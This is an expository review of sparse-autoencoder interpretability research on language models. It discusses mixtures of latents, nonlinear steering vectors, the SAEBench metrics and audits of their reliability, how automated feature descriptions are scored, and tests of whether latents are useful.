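One group of latents in Gemma fires on *of* in phrases about quantity. One latent is active for all of these phrases, while others respond mainly to "one of", "some of" or "all of". As the phrase changes from "some of" through "many of" and "almost all of" to "all of", activation shifts gradually from one latent to another. Two latents can therefore represent a range of quantities without a separate latent for each.

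Another group of latents, in GPT-2, fires on the days of the week. One of them looks like a second latent for Tuesday when examined alone, but in combination with the others it marks a day's name that has no space before it. A researcher who labelled each latent separately would miss this role.

Other groups seem to respond to ambiguity. In GPT-2, *how* activates one latent when it begins a question and another when it expresses degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". Both are active in "how I train you", which could be a question or part of a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the mixture may represent the model's uncertainty. Some uncertainty is unavoidable because GPT-2 has no access to the words after *how*. "Many of" is different because it expresses a quantity between "some of" and "all of". We can't tell from mixed activation alone whether a meaning is intermediate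 or undecided.

The mixtures also depend on the autoencoder. Latents fired together less often in larger dictionaries, and a sparser autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma divided the *of* phrases into more distinct categories. Clarke and colleagues chose their examples by searching for groups they could interpret, so the examples don't show how common the mixtures are.

### One direction with four effects

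A circle of weekdays is still compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, the broader idea that directions in a model's activations correspond to concepts. Olah argues that its essential requirements are that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector. Each point on a feature manifold then has its own direction, and moving further out along that direction strengthens the feature without changing its meaning.

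*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports exceptions to both requirements. The experiments use steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change what it writes. Hewitt trained a single vector v so that adding four different multiples of it steers a language model towards four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. If v always represented one concept, a larger multiple should produce more of the same effect, but here it produces a different effect. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

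These results show that a direction doesn't necessarily have the same meaning at every strength. A researcher who tests a steering vector at one strength can't assume it will have the same effect at another, or that two vectors will keep their effects when added. Counting directions could also underestimate the number of units, since one direction can have several effects.

These results don't show that models normally use directions in this way. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, much as a researcher who creates the pseudoword *banana/door* gives one form two unrelated meanings. The model's responses are real, but its activations on ordinary text may never move along v through all four strengths. Hewitt replies that steering vectors from autoencoders or averages of activations are no more natural, and that trained vectors steer better. That is a good reason to steer with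 trained vectors, but a vector can steer well even if the model doesn't use it itself. Hewitt accepts that some directions may still behave linearly.

The experiments also don't show that meanings are continuous. Four effects at four strengths could be four discrete units along one line. To find out, a researcher would need to measure the model's behaviour at many strengths in between.

### Telling a continuum from a set of units

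As with the separability of a word's uses, one way to distinguish the two is to check whether the error levels off as the number of clusters or latents grows. With real units, it would level off above zero because there is some variation around each unit, rather than fall to zero as it does for the seven points.

Researchers can also construct examples that change in small steps, such as times from Tuesday morning to Wednesday morning. The activations should stay close to those for Tuesday and then jump to those for Wednesday if the meanings are discrete, but move steadily between them if the meanings are continuous. The text before the measured token has to make the intended time clear, or an average of two possible readings could look like a meaning between them.

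A continuous representation can still have boundaries that affect behaviour, as Trott and Bergen found in people. Researchers could look for such boundaries in a model by changing its activations by equal amounts, sometimes within a supposed sense and sometimes across its boundary. If changes across the boundary alter the output much more, the boundary affects the model's behaviour even though there are no gaps between the activations.

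Such a test shouldn't force a discrete answer. *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* describes this problem in speech research, where making listeners choose between two sounds can make continuous perception look categorical, or the reverse. Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activation to many positions on and around the weekday circle, but recorded only the most probable day at each. That answer has to jump somewhere between Tuesday and Wednesday, even if the probabilities change smoothly. Recording the probabilities of all seven days would show whether they jump too.

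## Do the scoring problems return when features are evaluated?

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) points out that a large enough dictionary could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with only one latent active at a time, and we could still learn nothing useful about the model from it. Such a dictionary would be as useless as the answer that scored so well on V-measure by putting each occurrence of a word in its own cluster.

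Researchers have no gold standard for a model's features, so they test autoencoders for properties that they expect a good dictionary to have. SAEBench, a public set of tests, has eight metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written description of a latent predicts when it fires |
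| Sparse probing | How well a classifier that uses only a few latents recognises a known concept, such as sentiment |
| Absorption | How often specific latents take over from a general one |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan, in the model's answers, while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
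| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off latents removes a classifier's bias |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off one category's latents leaves the other categories alone |

SCR starts with a biased classifier. For example, researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using texts in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. They then switch off the latents most closely linked to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set of texts. The score is

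(A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before)

where A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the best possible is 90%, the score is 0.5.

TPP uses a separate classifier for each category. If switching off the latents for nurses lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by an average of 2, the score is 0.23.

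Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders and found that no setting was best on every metric. Sparser autoencoders often had latents that were easier to describe, while less sparse ones had better reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP scores. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and description scores but made absorption and SCR worse for most types of autoencoder. Similarly, V-measure and the paired F-score moved in opposite directions as the number of clusters grew in word sense induction. Karvonen and colleagues did not combine their metrics into a single score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

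### Testing the tests

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited five of these metrics and a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin had also worked on SAEBench.

To measure random noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma 2 2B autoencoder, changing only the random seed. For the newer version of sparse probing with five latents, a difference of 0.008 between two autoencoders is large enough to be reliable. For TPP with 50 latents switched off, the difference has to be 0.083, which is almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

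In another check, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, then compared each metric's ranking of the autoencoders with how closely their latents' directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing generally agreed well, with rank correlations of up to 0.87. For TPP, the correlation was −0.03 at the usual setting of ten latents. For SCR, it was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, where better autoencoders tended to get lower scores.

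Chanin also scored a perfect dictionary, made from the true features. Even at the usual setting, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Pedersen had described a similar failure for word senses, in which a program that gave exactly the right answer would have scored zero.

The remaining check followed autoencoders through training. With 500 latents switched off, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. The other metrics didn't have this fault, but most couldn't separate similar autoencoders. Chanin compared four versions of the Matryoshka design, training each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measurements distinguished the versions reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction.

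Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, but doesn't fully explain why they fail. TPP agreed better with the true quality when the test concerned features the dictionary had no room for, so it may partly reflect how latents mix features.

The audit weakens SAEBench's finding that Matryoshka autoencoders came first on five of the eight metrics, because two of those five were SCR and TPP. The Matryoshka autoencoders' advantage on absorption doesn't depend on either metric.

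Artificial features may behave differently from real ones, just as pseudowords may behave differently from real words. When Chanin changed how the artificial data were made, SCR's correlation with the true quality at the usual setting varied from 0.90 to −0.10. The automated interpretability and RAVEL metrics could not be checked this way because they need real language.

### Scoring a written description

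A large dictionary has far too many latents for people to examine by hand, so researchers have a language model describe them, much as GPT-4o described neurons for *NeuronScope*. Another model, or the same one, then uses the description to predict when the latent fires in new passages. There are three common ways to do this:

- In detection, the model judges whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage.
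- In fuzzing, it judges whether the latent fires on tokens that the researchers have marked.
- In simulation, it predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

Simulation is the most detailed test, but Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that it cost at least five times as much as fuzzing or detection. It also agreed less well than fuzzing with scores given by people. The rank correlations with those scores were 0.60 for simulation, 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

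Detection usually compares passages on which the latent fires with passages chosen at random, so an overly broad description can score very well. Suppose a latent fires only on the riverside sense of *bank*, but its description is "the word *bank*". Suppose also that one passage in 500 contains the word, and that nine in ten of those passages are about lenders. A model that follows the description will correctly classify every passage on which the latent fires and about 99.8% of the random ones. Its accuracy is 99.9%, although the description is wrong for 90% of the passages that contain *bank*. If the comparison passages all used *bank* in the financial sense, accuracy would fall to 50%, the same as guessing.

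A high detection score therefore doesn't show that a latent separates the senses of a word. PS-Eval avoids this particular problem because both sentences in each pair contain the word.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested how scores change when the labels for a unit in an image model become too broad. Correlation, the measure used in simulation, fell in more than 99% of cases. AUC, which some researchers use for detection, fell in only 51% to 59%. Recall never fell, because adding labels can't make a description miss anything.

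Newer tests include harder comparisons. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses passages where the latent does not fire but another latent with a similar direction does. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses passages where the latent almost fires, and also scores each latent with a description written for a different one.

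Researchers can also have a model write new passages that fit the description and check whether the latent fires on them. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that this penalises broad descriptions, while comparisons with random text penalise narrow ones. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists eight latents that fired on none of the new passages, even though their descriptions scored above 0.9. In three of these cases, the passages may be at fault because they began with the text meant to activate the latent.

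Even an accurate description may fit many latents. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" appeared 101 times. In some of their notes on those latents, the experts mentioned algebra or scientific writing, which the label omits. Descriptions can therefore hide cases where a dictionary has split a feature into several narrower latents. McCann proposes testing whether a description is enough to distinguish a latent's passages from those of its most similar neighbours.

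The labels may repeat because the 101 latents came from two models and 18 layers, and a model may well represent plural nouns in many of its layers. A label that fits several latents can still be correct, just as "a financial institution" is a correct definition of one sense of *bank* even if it also fits another word.

### A rule that ignores the description

The test passages can give away the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes information about latents. The site cuts each passage to 17 tokens around the latent's strongest activation, so the peak is usually on the ninth token. Chen tried a rule that ignores both the description and the text and answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked. It was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that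 had taken the test. Both figures give equal weight to passages where the latent fires and passages where it doesn't.

Pedersen's random clusters exposed a similar fault in the scoring of word senses. In both cases, an answer unrelated to meaning got a better score than programs designed to use meaning.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code. If the marks in the inactive passages were instead in random positions, the rule would score 88.0% and beat the language models on only 523 of 1,001 runs. A different rule only counts the marks, so their positions don't affect its score of 96.9%.

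The language models don't seem to have relied on the position of the marks. In the few passages where relying on the ninth token would give the wrong answer, they rarely gave that answer. Their scores may therefore still be informative, but researchers can't tell how informative by comparing them with 50%.

Chen also built a simulation test from ordinary passages cut at random points, which removes the clue. Predictions from a commercial model called Jev had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right descriptions, and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among the latents. So the descriptions contain information about when latents fire, though a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

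The test setup can affect description scores more than the autoencoder does. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that choices such as which texts to use account for most of the variation in these scores. Two research groups may therefore report different scores for equally good dictionaries.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models can't write or understand anything, but the descriptions of the autoencoders' latents often scored about as well as those from the trained models. The gap in scores was clear in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, but narrow in the largest, with 6.9 billion.

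A random network still gives each word a characteristic activation. An autoencoder trained on these activations can therefore have a latent that fires on *bank*, and "the word *bank*" describes it accurately. Heap and colleagues found that latents from the random networks mostly fired on one token or a few. In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. The description scores didn't reflect this difference.

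The random network is a different kind of baseline from the random clusters that received a high V-measure, because it preserves a great deal of information about the text and random clusters contain none. Heap and colleagues also ran a test closer to random clustering, in which they gave a trained model a new random vector in place of each token, so that even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common. Description scores then fell to about chance level. Fuzzing therefore passes a test that V-measure failed, but it can't show whether a latent reflects something the model learned or only a word in its input.

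Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, using the metrics from their benchmark, SAEBench. Autoencoders for the trained model generally scored much higher than those for the random one, except on TPP. They warn that SAEBench is meant for comparing autoencoders on the same model, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Still, several metrics together can separate cases that description scores alone do not.

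Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the autoencoder instead. They froze some of its weights at random values or allowed them to move only a little during training. The restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones:

| | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
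| Description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they look, because the restricted latents could still learn a lot. The best reconstruction came from the mildest restriction, which kept the cosine between each latent's direction and its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. A direction that moves this far can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to it at the start. The closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the feature. When the directions were frozen, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the RAVEL score to about 0.6.

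The sparse probing results are more worrying, because in one comparison completely frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. The encoder could still learn when each latent should fire, which may be enough for a classifier. Korznikov and colleagues also suspect that chance matches play a part, the problem Enkhbayar's knockoffs were meant to solve. They present their results as criticism of the metrics, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

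### Finding the odd one out

Some tests don't need descriptions or lists of correct answers. They come from research on topic models, programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into topics. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) showed people the five most probable words of a topic and one word from elsewhere, and asked them to pick the intruder. Most people would easily find *apple* among *dog*, *cat*, *horse*, *pig* and *cow*. If a topic has no clear theme, they have to guess and will be right one time in six.

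Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The model that usually predicted unseen text best had the topics that people found least coherent. People also tended to do worse when the words on the list had more senses in WordNet. Reconstruction error is a similarly imperfect guide to an autoencoder's quality.

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues adapted the idea to word senses in a test they called the police lineup. The program receives an ambiguous word and 20 candidate senses, each represented by eight related words. For *bat*, one candidate includes *nocturnal*, *wing* and *cave*, another includes *cricket* and *baseball*, and a false one includes *court*, *lawyer* and *judge*. The test has 200 words with an average of 3.5 true senses.

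When the program chose four candidates for each word, 65% of its choices were correct (precision), and it found 75% of the true senses (recall). Choosing four at random would give about 18% precision and 20% recall. The program had to use the word vectors as well as the atoms of discourse, because the atoms alone are too coarse. The false candidates are senses of other randomly chosen words, so the test, like most pseudoword tests, provides little evidence about how well the program distinguishes closely related senses.

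Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied the intruder test to latents. The judge sees four passages on which a latent fires and one on which it doesn't, with some tokens highlighted in each, and has to find the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For 56 latents from a small language model, human judges were right 65% of the time, although they were the researchers themselves. They found the intruder at least 80% of the time for about a third of the latents. A language model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, so it can probably do most of the judging.

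*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since applied the test to a model that predicts protein structure. It found that 61 of 141 latents scored significantly above chance, compared with about seven expected by luck.

However, a high score doesn't prove that a latent is monosemantic. Suppose a unit fires on citations and on Korean text equally often. A judge who can recognise both has to guess only when three of the four passages are of one kind and one is of the other, because then the odd passage and the intruder both lack a partner. This happens half the time, and half of those guesses are wrong, so overall accuracy is 75%, which is higher than the average for the latents in Paulo and Belrose's test. If the second use makes up only 10% of firings, accuracy is 85%.

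The test also takes all four passages from firings of similar strength. If a unit fires strongly for the *Titanic* and weakly for steam engines, the judge may never see both uses together. Paulo and Belrose partly addressed this with a version in which the latent fires on all five passages, but one firing is much stronger or weaker than the others. When four firings were among the strongest and one was among the weakest, a language model found the odd one 51% of the time. It would have done no better than chance, 20%, if most latents only detected whether one thing was present. So for many latents, weak firings look different from strong ones. The weak firings could reflect another meaning, a lower degree of the same meaning, or interference.

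Splitting a feature among ten latents carries no penalty either, because each latent can be perfectly coherent. Homogeneity had the same weakness as a measure of word senses. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) addresses this weakness in topic models by adding a test in which people see a list that may mix words from two topics. If they can't tell that the list is mixed, the topics are probably too similar. Researchers could mix passages from two latents in the same way to test whether people can tell them apart.

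### Are the latents useful?

Klapaftis and Manandhar wanted to judge induced senses by how much they helped in an application. Researchers have run tests of this kind on sparse autoencoders, and many of the results are negative.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on latents with classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. An encoder computes its latents from the activations, so they can't add information about the text, but they might arrange that information so that a concept is easier to learn, especially from few or unreliable examples. According to Chanin's summary, the classifiers trained on activations did better when labels were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data.

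Results for steering were similar. Chanin reports that in *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues steered models better by putting instructions in the prompt than by using latents. A vector made by subtracting the average activation without a concept from the average with it also worked better than the latents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then reported negative results in 2025, including on a safety-relevant classification task, and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

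Other comparisons are more favourable to autoencoders. In SAEBench, a classifier that used a few latents did clearly better than one that used the same number of the model's own coordinates. Fereidouni and colleagues likewise found in 2026 that autoencoders were usually better than a model's own units for suppressing a single concept. These results are consistent with the negative ones because the baselines differ. Latents can be better than individual coordinates and still worse than a classifier that combines all the coordinates.

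Classifiers and prompts have an advantage over autoencoders because the researcher has already decided what to look for. Word sense disambiguation has the same advantage over induction. A program trained on labelled examples of two senses of *ring* may tell them apart very well, but it can't discover that mathematicians use the word in another sense. Autoencoders could therefore be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, even if a trained classifier is better at recognising them afterwards.

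Kantamneni and colleagues make a version of this argument. An ordinary classifier finds a single broad direction for the category it was trained on, while a classifier that uses latents can be broken down into several narrower parts. For example, one useful latent fired on "living room" in English but not in French. In a test of whether a historical figure was male, another useful latent fired on references to women.

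They also found latents that were useful for a task but seemed unrelated to it, and others whose automatic descriptions were wrong. They acknowledge that researchers might have made the same discoveries with ordinary classifiers. To test whether autoencoders help with discovery, researchers could hide an unusual pattern in a model's training data and give teams with and without an autoencoder the same amount of time to find it.
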